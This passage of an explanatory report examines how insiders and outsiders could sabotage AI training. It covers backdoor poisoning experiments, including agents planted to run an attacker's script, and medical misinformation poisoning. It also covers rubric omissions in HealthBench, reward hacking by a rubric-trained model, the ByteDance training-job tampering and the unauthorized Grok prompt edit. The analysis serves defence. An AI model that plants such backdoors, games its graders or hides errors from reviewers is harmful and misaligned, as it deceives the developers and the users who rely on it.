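Here s is the share of triggered requests that the model complies with, n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. For s to reach 80%, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their results about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with n.

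They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The model did so more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

Suppose a contractor writes ten example answers a day. Writing 90 bad ones would take nine working days, and they would make up 9% of a set of 1,000 examples but only 0.09% of a set of 100,000. If the attack instead required 5% of the examples to be bad, roughly the share Rando and Tramèr needed to change a chatbot through ratings, the contractor would have to write 5,000 for the larger set, which would take about two years. If 90 were enough for a set of any size, hiring a thousand more honest contractors would give the developer almost no protection against this one.

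To add the trigger, however, the person would need to write the questions as well as the answers. Only the examples that reach training matter, and any reviewer who read the poisoned examples in the Llama experiment would probably reject them, because each was an odd phrase followed by compliance with a harmful request.

The effect of poisoned examples also depends on the training settings and the order of the examples, which a contractor normally doesn't control. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20. In Llama's fine-tuning, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the behaviour. When they all came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and they had little effect if the learning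 rate shrank towards the end of training.

### Medical misinformation that competes with true text

A trigger is an artificial phrase, so accurate text about other things doesn't affect what a model learns about it. In the study that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, by contrast, the false documents had to compete with true ones on the same subjects.

The researchers worked with the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, it contained more than 14 million references to the medical topics they studied, in about 4.5% of its documents. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics with it, and trained models on the altered data. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull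 without anaesthesia.

Clinicians then reviewed the models' answers for content that could harm a patient. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topic and on other medical subjects. After the researchers had gradually reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports.

That 7% includes errors that an untouched model would have made anyway. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them. The wording doesn't make clear whether the increase is in percentage points or relative to the clean model's rate. If a clean model gave 50 harmful answers in 1,000, the poisoned one would give 98 in the first case and about 52 in the second. Even an increase of 4.8 percentage points is a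 much weaker effect than a trigger that works most of the time.

Despite the damage, the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, which NYU Langone says the researchers had not expected. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes the same problem at a later stage of training. GPT-4o scored about the same on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples.

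Alber and colleagues tried to catch harmful answers after the model had written them. Their method compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which condition. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

This would probably work less well against edge-case sabotage, because the database may have no entry for a rare complication, and an answer that omits the complication contains no false statement to flag.

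The attacker in this study is an outsider who hides false articles in web pages for developers to collect, not an insider. The study reports its results as shares of the training data, so they don't show that a fixed number of articles would have the same effect on a larger collection. A share of 0.001% is about six times what 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for medical tools already in use that look up documents or act on their own, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

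### When clean examples make the poison stronger

Adding clean data made little difference in the 250-document study, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can help the attacker.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a public language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed Michael's lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone had no effect, and a model trained on twenty times as many of them answered in German at most 4% of the time.

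A test with mislabelled images is closer to an annotator's work. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to the corner of each of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled only 9.8% of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%, and the classifier almost never made the same mistake on images without a patch.

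Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together, so the label "7" could go with either, and the classifier mostly links it to the digits. Clean images show the same digits without the patch and with the right labels, which leaves only the patch to account for the "7".

Something similar might happen with a rare tumour that has a distinctive look. If an annotator labels every such scan "healthy", thousands of correctly labelled ordinary tumours could teach the model that the distinctive look means a scan is healthy. No one has tested this with natural features of medical images, and a rare tumour differs from an ordinary one by more than a patch in the corner of the image. But developers can't rely on honest work on common cases to dilute bad work on rare ones. A developer who checks a suspicious batch by training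 a model on it alone might also see nothing wrong.

The attacker still needs a minimum number of examples. In another experiment, the researchers took bird names from a book published in 1838. They fine-tuned models to give a user called Michael the names that are no longer in use, and to give other users the names that are still current. With 600 examples of the old names and 20,000 of the current ones, Google's Gemma model answered Michael's questions on other subjects like someone from the 19th century 77.3% of the time. With 100 examples of the old names and the same total amount of data, it did so 7.7% of the time.

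### What survives the rest of training

A behaviour planted early has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show their planted behaviour would survive realistic post-training. In one test, they further fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained with 90 and 180 poisoned examples, on German questions answered in English. A hundred of these German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In the half-trained public model, 2,000 such examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

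*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. This is close to the 50 to 90 examples that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But further training with DPO on clean preference data stopped the trigger from working. A contractor could therefore plant a behaviour with 90 examples and still have no effect on the chatbot that customers use.

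Poisoned pre-training text has since proved more durable than these results suggest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run a script from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared. All the training after pre-training was clean, and included example answers, preference data and practice on checkable tasks.

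When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the behaviour survived clean fine-tuning in models of every size. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts per prompt and counted any prompt where at least one attempt produced the command. That happened for 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. The fine-tuning brought the behaviour out, because the models had to learn the chat format before they could produce the command. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning.

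These high rates required a lot of documents. With an artificial trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5% at the same dose, which was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly's experiment, it ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The 1.4% figure is rough, because it comes from a single training run and a run with more poison scored lower. It still shows how much the number of documents needed depends on the behaviour, since running a particular command after several rounds of clean training is harder to learn than writing gibberish.

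Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size at the 0.1% dose, the only one they tried on all three sizes. But all their models trained on the same amount of text, so their experiment, unlike Souly's, doesn't separate the effect of the number of bad documents from the effect of their share of the training text. The largest model in either study has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and no public experiment has shown whether 250 documents would be enough for a model that large.

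Poisoned post-training data can reach a developer from outside as well as from its own contractors. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. These are supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with outside material that the developer builds on. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow tested a similar route, pairing a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in an agent's fine-tuning data. They suggest that an attacker could contribute such examples to an open dataset that developers trust. An outsider who can do this has much the same power as a contractor who writes examples, without having to be hired. Neither report is evidence that a contractor has poisoned a developer's data.

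### From a trigger to a neglected edge case

The experiments don't support the conclusion that 250 neglected edge cases, or 90, could spoil a model. The training data contains no correct examples of a trigger to counteract the bad ones, whereas other specialists usually contribute correct examples of a rare disease.

Under the preference-data formula from earlier experiments, if a model learns about a case separately from everything else, training settles when the better answer leads by log(h/w) points. Here h is the number of answer pairs on that case that raters judged correctly, and w is the number they judged wrongly. For example, one specialist might reverse 90 ratings about a rare drug interaction.

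| Correct ratings from others | Share of the topic's ratings that are wrong | Better answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −2.2 points |
| 90 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 2.4 points |

The formula doesn't include the size of the whole data set, so the specialist's share of all the ratings doesn't matter, as in the 250-document study. But the specialist's share of the ratings within the topic matters a great deal, as in Jagielski's experiments with small groups. For a trigger, h is zero, so the attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour at all.

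The formula is a simplification, because models apply what they learn from one case to others. This helped the attacker in Alber's tests, where the models gave more harmful answers, some of them on other topics, even though at least 99% of the relevant text on the chosen topic was untouched. It helped the defender in Souly's test with German questions. The hundred examples taught the model to answer in English when German would have been natural, and this weakened the planted behaviour.

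Clarke's clean examples had the opposite effect from Souly's, although both sets lacked the trigger. The order of training may explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean examples in with the poisoned ones, which let the model learn by contrast, while Souly's came afterwards and overwrote what the model had learned. If so, a developer would do better to train last on a fresh set of correct examples of the rare case than to add more ordinary data at the start.

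An edge case is most like a trigger when only one person supplies examples of it. If that person is a hospital's sole expert on a disease, or the only contractor who writes answers about an obscure tax rule, the fine-tuning data may contain no honest examples to counteract the bad ones. The model can recognise such a case without a secret phrase, much as Hu's agents reacted to file paths they had never seen in training. A few dozen consistently bad answers might then be enough, unless the model has already learned the right answer in pre-training or a later stage corrects it. That is a reasonable guess from these experiments, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it, with a plausible wrong answer, a naturally rare case and a controlled number of honest examples.

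These results don't apply to an insider who only skips rare cases, because skipping adds no documents to the training data. Filtering biology out of pre-training text meant deleting tens of millions of documents.

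## HealthBench and the experts who write grading criteria

An expert who writes grading criteria decides what earns marks, so leaving out one criterion affects the score of every answer to that question. The best-documented example is HealthBench, a medical test for chatbots that OpenAI released in May 2025. Nobody has alleged that any of the physicians who wrote its criteria sabotaged it. It is useful here because outside researchers have examined its criteria closely, and some have used it to train models as well as test them.

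### How physicians wrote the test

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties produced them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good reply should contain, and negative points penalise something it should avoid. A grading model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides separately whether it meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

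score = total points of the criteria met / total positive points available

and a model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Physicians wrote most of the criteria, each for a single conversation. A set of 34 *consensus criteria* recurs across many conversations and required agreement among several physicians. They cover general matters, such as when to send someone to emergency care or ask for more information.

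Even with agreed criteria, physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same reply, and their judgments conflicted in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI, using its own measure, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and found that the grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

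Only 2.4% of the variation in judgments came from consistent differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another. Most of the variation (81.8%) was specific to the case. A physician who marked everything harshly would therefore stand out, but one who misjudged a few cases on one topic would be hard to distinguish from the others.

These figures describe how physicians apply existing criteria. They don't measure how often two physicians would write the same criteria for a conversation, which matters more for omissions.

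### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but a rubric can also take the place of a reward model trained on preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with a seven-billion-parameter model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, marked them against a rubric. In one version, the reward for each answer was

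r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Under the formula above, a behaviour that no criterion mentions earns nothing, so an answer with an unlisted warning scores no higher than the same answer without it. In another version, which usually worked better, the second model read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of ten, so it could in principle have used its own medical knowledge to detect a missing warning.

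Experts can shape a rubric without writing it. Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of their rubrics, guided by reference answers from experts or stronger models. If a reference answer omits a warning, a rubric derived from it will probably omit it too.

In one comparison, researchers trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it. Models trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for machine-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for machine-written rubrics without them. Some expert input clearly helped, but the experts didn't have to write the criteria themselves.

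### A dangerous answer with full marks

Suppose someone who takes azathioprine for Crohn's disease describes repeated attacks of pain and swelling in one big toe, and asks what causes them and how to prevent them. The likely cause is gout, and a common preventive drug is allopurinol. But allopurinol slows the breakdown of azathioprine, which can then build up and stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. Few people take both drugs, so this is an edge case.

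A physician writes a rubric with three criteria. One answer correctly identifies gout and explains clearly how to start taking allopurinol, but doesn't mention azathioprine. A second answer gives the same explanation and adds that the person must not start allopurinol until a doctor has dealt with its interaction with azathioprine.

| Criterion | Points available | Dangerous answer | Safe answer |
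|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies gout | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives clear advice on prevention | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns about allopurinol with azathioprine | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score with all three criteria** | | **10/20 = 50%** | **20/20 = 100%** |
| **Score without the last criterion** | | **10/10 = 100%** | **10/10 = 100%** |

Removing the last criterion doubles the dangerous answer's score, because the total available drops by ten points. The developer therefore sees a better result.

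It could also make training favour the dangerous answer. If the grading model marked the advice as less clear because of the warning, the safe answer would lose five points and score 50%, while the dangerous one would still score 100%.

A general criterion might not help. Some HealthBench rubrics award five points if the reply contains no factually incorrect information. The dangerous answer could earn those points too, because the person probably has gout and allopurinol does prevent attacks.

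### Why a missing criterion is harder to catch than a wrong label

A second expert can check a label against the scan, but a reviewer who opens the shortened gout rubric sees only two sensible, correct criteria. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to think of the interaction unprompted.

Few reviewers may be able to do that in a narrow field. Borgohain and Mariathas used a model to sort 29,511 graded cases by specialty, and it assigned 6,011 to family medicine and 44 to vascular surgery.

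The usual check on training, testing the model on questions it hasn't seen, can fail too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, both the training and the test conversations in the comparison above came from HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also describes a random split, with 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. Splitting the data shows whether a model has merely memorised the training questions, but it can't reveal what is missing from the criteria for both sets.

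Suppose one physician wrote the rubrics for all ten conversations about gout and azathioprine, and left out the warning every time. A random split would put about eight of them in training and two in the test. The model would get no reward for giving the warning during training, and its test score wouldn't drop if it left the warning out. A wrong label can also corrupt both training and test data, but anyone who relabelled the test set could find it.

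Reviewers do find faults in criteria that exist. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan, with physicians checking about 1,000 criteria. Of the 67 items that reviewers flagged, roughly a third had problems that came from the original rubrics:

- In a conversation about a patient with severe chest pain, one criterion took away eight points for explaining what to do until the ambulance arrived. The reviewers changed −8 to +8.
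- A reply to a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant could earn seven points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, and lose ten for the same advice. The contradiction came from merging several physicians' rubrics.
- One criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like."

Ordinary error is the more natural explanation for the reversed points, because the same collection also contains unfinished sentences and contradictions. But a saboteur might also produce such reversals, and a model trained on them would learn to withhold first-aid instructions.

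The whole project added only ten new criteria to the original. Either little was missing or the reviewers rarely noticed what was missing. This is weak evidence about whether the original had gaps, because the physicians were mainly adapting the rubrics to Japanese medicine rather than looking for gaps. Other results suggest that the gaps are real.

### Measured effects of incomplete rubrics

Farrow and colleagues tested whether HealthBench's rubrics would detect medical errors. They took replies from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model, which did not see the criteria, insert a single error into each. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. GPT-4.1 then scored both versions of each reply.

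| Error inserted | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| Unsafe drug or drug combination for that patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |

The errors in the second row are closest to the gout example. The rubrics penalised them a little over half the time, though this figure comes from only 44 pairs of replies. The rubrics had no deliberate gaps, but they mostly failed to penalise wrong doses, probably because a physician writing a rubric can't anticipate every wrong number.

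In a separate test, the researchers deliberately removed criteria from machine-written rubrics for medical questions. Each question had one correct and one false answer. After they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the two answers tied in 39% of the hardest pairs, up from 3.6%. This shows directly that deleting such criteria can hide errors in scoring, but no model was trained on the shortened rubrics.

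Gunjal and colleagues, who were studying how to design rubrics, also removed criteria deliberately, and they did train models on what was left. A model trained on all the machine-written criteria scored 37.2% on the held-out HealthBench conversations. Keeping only the criteria marked essential lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing all the criteria about pitfalls, meaning common or serious mistakes to avoid, gave the same 37.2% as the full set.

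Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the machine-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful. Farrow's results suggest the model may also have become worse at avoiding some mistakes that HealthBench's rubrics didn't detect. Mishandling a rare drug interaction would in any case have little effect on an average over 1,000 conversations.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the clearest harm to a trained model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't.

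The judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without using the rubrics.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or avoiding something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, more of them false. HealthBench is imbalanced in the same way but less so, with 76.1% of the weight on including something and 22.5% on being correct or avoiding something.

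These gaps were not deliberate. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation between the missing criteria and the decline, since they didn't add the criteria and retrain the model. The judges were AI models, not physicians. Still, the model improved by its rubric while other measures of its answers got worse, which is what a saboteur who left out criteria would want. The decline was general, whereas a saboteur's omission would affect one kind of case and be harder to see.

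### Multiple authors, consensus and independent tests

If several experts write criteria for each rubric and the developer merges their lists, a dishonest expert can't remove a criterion that someone else wrote. This protects against omission better than majority voting protects against false ratings, because a dishonest rater can cancel an honest rater's vote.

Suppose each honest physician has a 30% chance of thinking of the azathioprine interaction, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the finished rubric includes it when three physicians write criteria separately.

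| Rule for including a criterion | All three honest | One leaves it out on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Any one author wrote it | 65.7% | 51.0% |
| At least two authors wrote it | 21.6% | 9.0% |

An honest sole author would include the interaction 30% of the time, and a dishonest one never would. Requiring agreement therefore makes rare points more likely to be omitted, even when everyone is honest. Consensus is a good defence against false or eccentric criteria, but it favours what most physicians already know. The interaction is more likely to be included if physicians vote on a list of proposed criteria, because one who would never have thought of it may recognise it at once.

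HealthBench's consensus criteria are general, and general criteria are poor at exposing particular errors. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often a reply would outscore its altered version, counting a tie as half. The result was 54% for criteria shared across questions and 61% for criteria specific to one question. A result of 50% would mean the criteria could not tell the two versions apart.

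Merging every author's list also has drawbacks, as the antidepressant rubric shows. Someone has to resolve the contradictions, and that person can delete criteria. In the Japanese project, reviewers removed penalties that repeated a positive criterion in reverse, such as one for failing to recommend urgent care. This makes scoring fairer but removes a backup, since a saboteur would otherwise have had to leave out both the reward and the penalty.

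More review doesn't guarantee rubrics with more criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench with 525 tasks for clinicians, uses several levels of physician scoring. Yet Farrow and colleagues found that it averages only 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, and that inserting errors left 89.2% of its scores unchanged.

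Some researchers try to fix the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that a model can't learn to exploit one fixed list, although this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.

An independent test is the stronger safeguard, but it has to differ from the training criteria in more than who wrote it. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked their models on HealthBench, which they hadn't used for training. When a weak grading model supplied the rewards, the HealthBench score peaked and then fell, a correct sign of a problem. With the stronger grader, the score kept rising to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Different people had written HealthBench, but like the training criteria, it mostly rewarded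 answers for what they included.

Checking an answer's claims against outside evidence can catch errors that no grading criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of replies that HealthBench had scored equally. An automated fact-checker identified the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies, though some of those claims may have been real errors. The test excluded omissions, because a missing warning leaves a fact-checker with no claim to check. For the gout answer, the developer would still need a test written by someone who knew about azathioprine.

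## Insiders who did alter AI systems at ByteDance and xAI

An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has admitted interfering with a colleague's training jobs in 2024. The AI company xAI says someone bypassed its review process in 2025 and changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Nobody has accused either insider of touching labels, ratings or rubrics. The intern's former colleagues accuse him of corrupting what two models learned from, which would be much closer to data poisoning, but no court has confirmed this.

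### The ByteDance case in 2024

Tian Keyu began his internship at ByteDance in 2021. By his own account, he had been in his research group longer than any other intern when the trouble started. The group, part of the company's commercial technology team, worked on models that generate images and video.

In an internal notice on 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. The resources at issue were mainly GPUs, the chips that train AI models. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the notice.

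The company ended his internship in August and left further discipline to his university. It also notified two industry bodies that deal with fraud and misconduct, according to the South China Morning Post.

The affair became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media described an attack on 8,000 GPUs and losses of $10 million or more. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". It also said that the intern had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

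A rough calculation supports ByteDance's account of the financial loss. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on a document by Tian's former colleagues, describes a cluster of about 100 machines with several hundred GPUs. If it had 800 GPUs that each cost $2 an hour to run, the whole cluster would cost $38,400 a day, and wasting $10 million would take 260 days. Even Tian's harshest critics accuse him of only about five months of sabotage. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which may have been a large part of the cost.

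On 25 November 2024, a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted a lawsuit in which ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. At the same assumed prices, $1.1 million would pay for about 29 days of the cluster. TechNode reported that legal experts thought the demand was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

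Suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. A company insider told Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, that ByteDance sued because Tian had repeatedly denied the accusations, blamed another intern and gone to the police to complain of defamation. In December, a paper he had led at ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences.

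### What the court decided

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Accounts differ on the full penalty. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a ruling under which Tian also forfeits all his wages. Tian has said that the 500,000 yuan was the sum of three years' wages and some of the company's legal costs. He called the amount fair and said he had apologised in front of the judge.

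The ruling establishes that Tian broke his contract, but it doesn't quantify the damage or show what happened to any model. The failure of the larger claim also doesn't clear him of the wider accusations, because a claim for damages can fail if the company doesn't prove its losses, or for legal reasons that have little to do with the facts.

### Two accounts of the tampering

Tian gave his account on a podcast released on 12 October 2026. Former colleagues responded almost immediately with a long document on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Investors had by then put nearly $30 million into Tian's new company, and the document urged them to check his record. The former colleagues therefore had a reason to present the case against him as strongly as they could, while Tian had a reason to play it down.

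| | ByteDance in 2024 | Tian in 2026 | Former colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | a research project | one intern's jobs, about five times | LlamaGen, an image project, and then Goku, a video project |
| Method | writing and altering code | a program that stopped or froze the jobs | many altered files, including some that training used to read its data |

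According to Tian, a new intern had been taking other people's GPUs and shutting down their programs, and the team's leader did nothing when the team complained. Tian says he asked GPT to write a program that would stop or freeze the newcomer's jobs so that the others could have the GPUs back. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him describing this as "simple justice", though he also called it immature and the wrong way to deal with the problem. He denies that he was short of GPUs himself or that he touched anyone else's experiments. He also rejects the word "poisoning", unlike the anonymous insiders behind Poison Fountain, a campaign that openly calls for spoiling training data.

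Z Finance argues that this motive doesn't fit the facts. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, and its problems began before there was any competition for resources. Freezing a large job also leaves its GPUs idle instead of freeing them for others. The argument about LlamaGen is strong only if Tian caused its problems, which he has not admitted. The argument about freezing is a fair objection to his own account, since he says he sometimes froze the jobs.

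He also told the podcast that he had never denied what he did. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports from 2024, although the most detailed one came from an unnamed person at ByteDance.

According to the former colleagues, the Goku team spent May to July trying to work out why its training kept failing. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. Tian attended their meetings, so he could follow what they planned to check next. On 30 July, someone found altered code on one of the machines. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for that machine had used it. When his manager asked why he had logged in, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, the team found scripts in his personal directory that seemed to account for the failures.

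This is better evidence than an anonymous rumour, because the accusers have given their names and cite records that others could check. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of them and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. 君泽's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, counts five named witnesses. Their names show that they were in a position to know, but the logs and files have reached the public only through them. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) rightly cautions that these are one side's allegations, and that a firm conclusion needs the original evidence and a court's findings. Tian had not publicly answered the technical claims when Z Finance published its account on 15 October.

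### Why broken training code rarely teaches a chosen error

In its simplest form, each step of training follows the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the learning rate. The remaining term, g, comes from comparing the model's predictions with the labels on a small batch of examples. It shows which way to move the parameters to reduce the error.

A false label affects g only through its own example, so false labels on a rare tumour cause errors mainly on that tumour.

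Stopping a training job teaches the model nothing false, and the team can restart from its last saved copy. Tian admits only to stopping jobs. If he is telling the truth, he wasted computing power and his colleagues' time but did little to change the finished model.

Changing the code that carries out the training steps is more harmful, but the harm is usually general. The same few lines of code handle every example, so a fault in them makes the model worse at common and rare cases alike, or makes the run collapse. This resembles indiscriminate poisoning, which a developer should notice at the first proper test. The Goku team noticed that something was wrong but took more than two months to find the cause. An engineer could in principle write code that treated one kind of example differently, but nobody has accused Tian of doing so.

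Two of the former colleagues' allegations are closer to data tampering. The first concerns LlamaGen, which learned to make images from captioned pictures. A separate language model, T5, first turned the captions into numbers that LlamaGen could use. The former colleagues accuse Tian of corrupting the team's shared copy of T5. According to 快科技, training recovered once the project's author downloaded a fresh copy. Z Finance instead describes noise in the stored numbers, not in T5 itself. In both accounts, the pictures and captions were intact, but LlamaGen received a garbled form of the captions.

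According to Z Finance, the sabotaged model produced broken patches of colour and never learned to connect words with pictures. A saboteur who wanted to spoil only rare cases would have had to corrupt the numbers for only a few unusual captions.

In the second allegation, Z Finance reports that someone altered how Goku read its training data, so that training repeated some examples dozens of times and missed many others altogether. That amounts to omission, although the missing examples were random.

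Random omission can still do the most harm to rare cases. If a run misses 30% of its examples at random, a kind of scene that appears in only one example has a 30% chance of disappearing from the training data, while a kind that appears in ten has a chance of about 0.0006% (0.3¹⁰). A video model trained this way might do worse on unusual scenes, as Feldman's long-tail argument implies. But nobody has published a test of Goku on such scenes, and the team often had to throw away the saved copies of the model from its troubled runs.

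### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI's case involved no training at all. Companies usually give a chatbot a *system prompt*, a set of written instructions that the model reads before the user's message. If s is the system prompt and x is the user's message, the model draws its answer y from

P(y | s, x; θ)

Training changes a model's parameters, so a model that has learned from bad data keeps the fault until someone retrains or corrects it. Editing the system prompt changes only the model's instructions, so it affects new answers immediately, and restoring the old text removes the effect.

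At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on X. xAI gave the time in a statement that Gizmodo reproduced. The edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI didn't name.

Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white people there, in replies on unrelated topics. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok's answer turned to the same subject, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), which says the behavior lasted a few hours. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, counted dozens of such replies.

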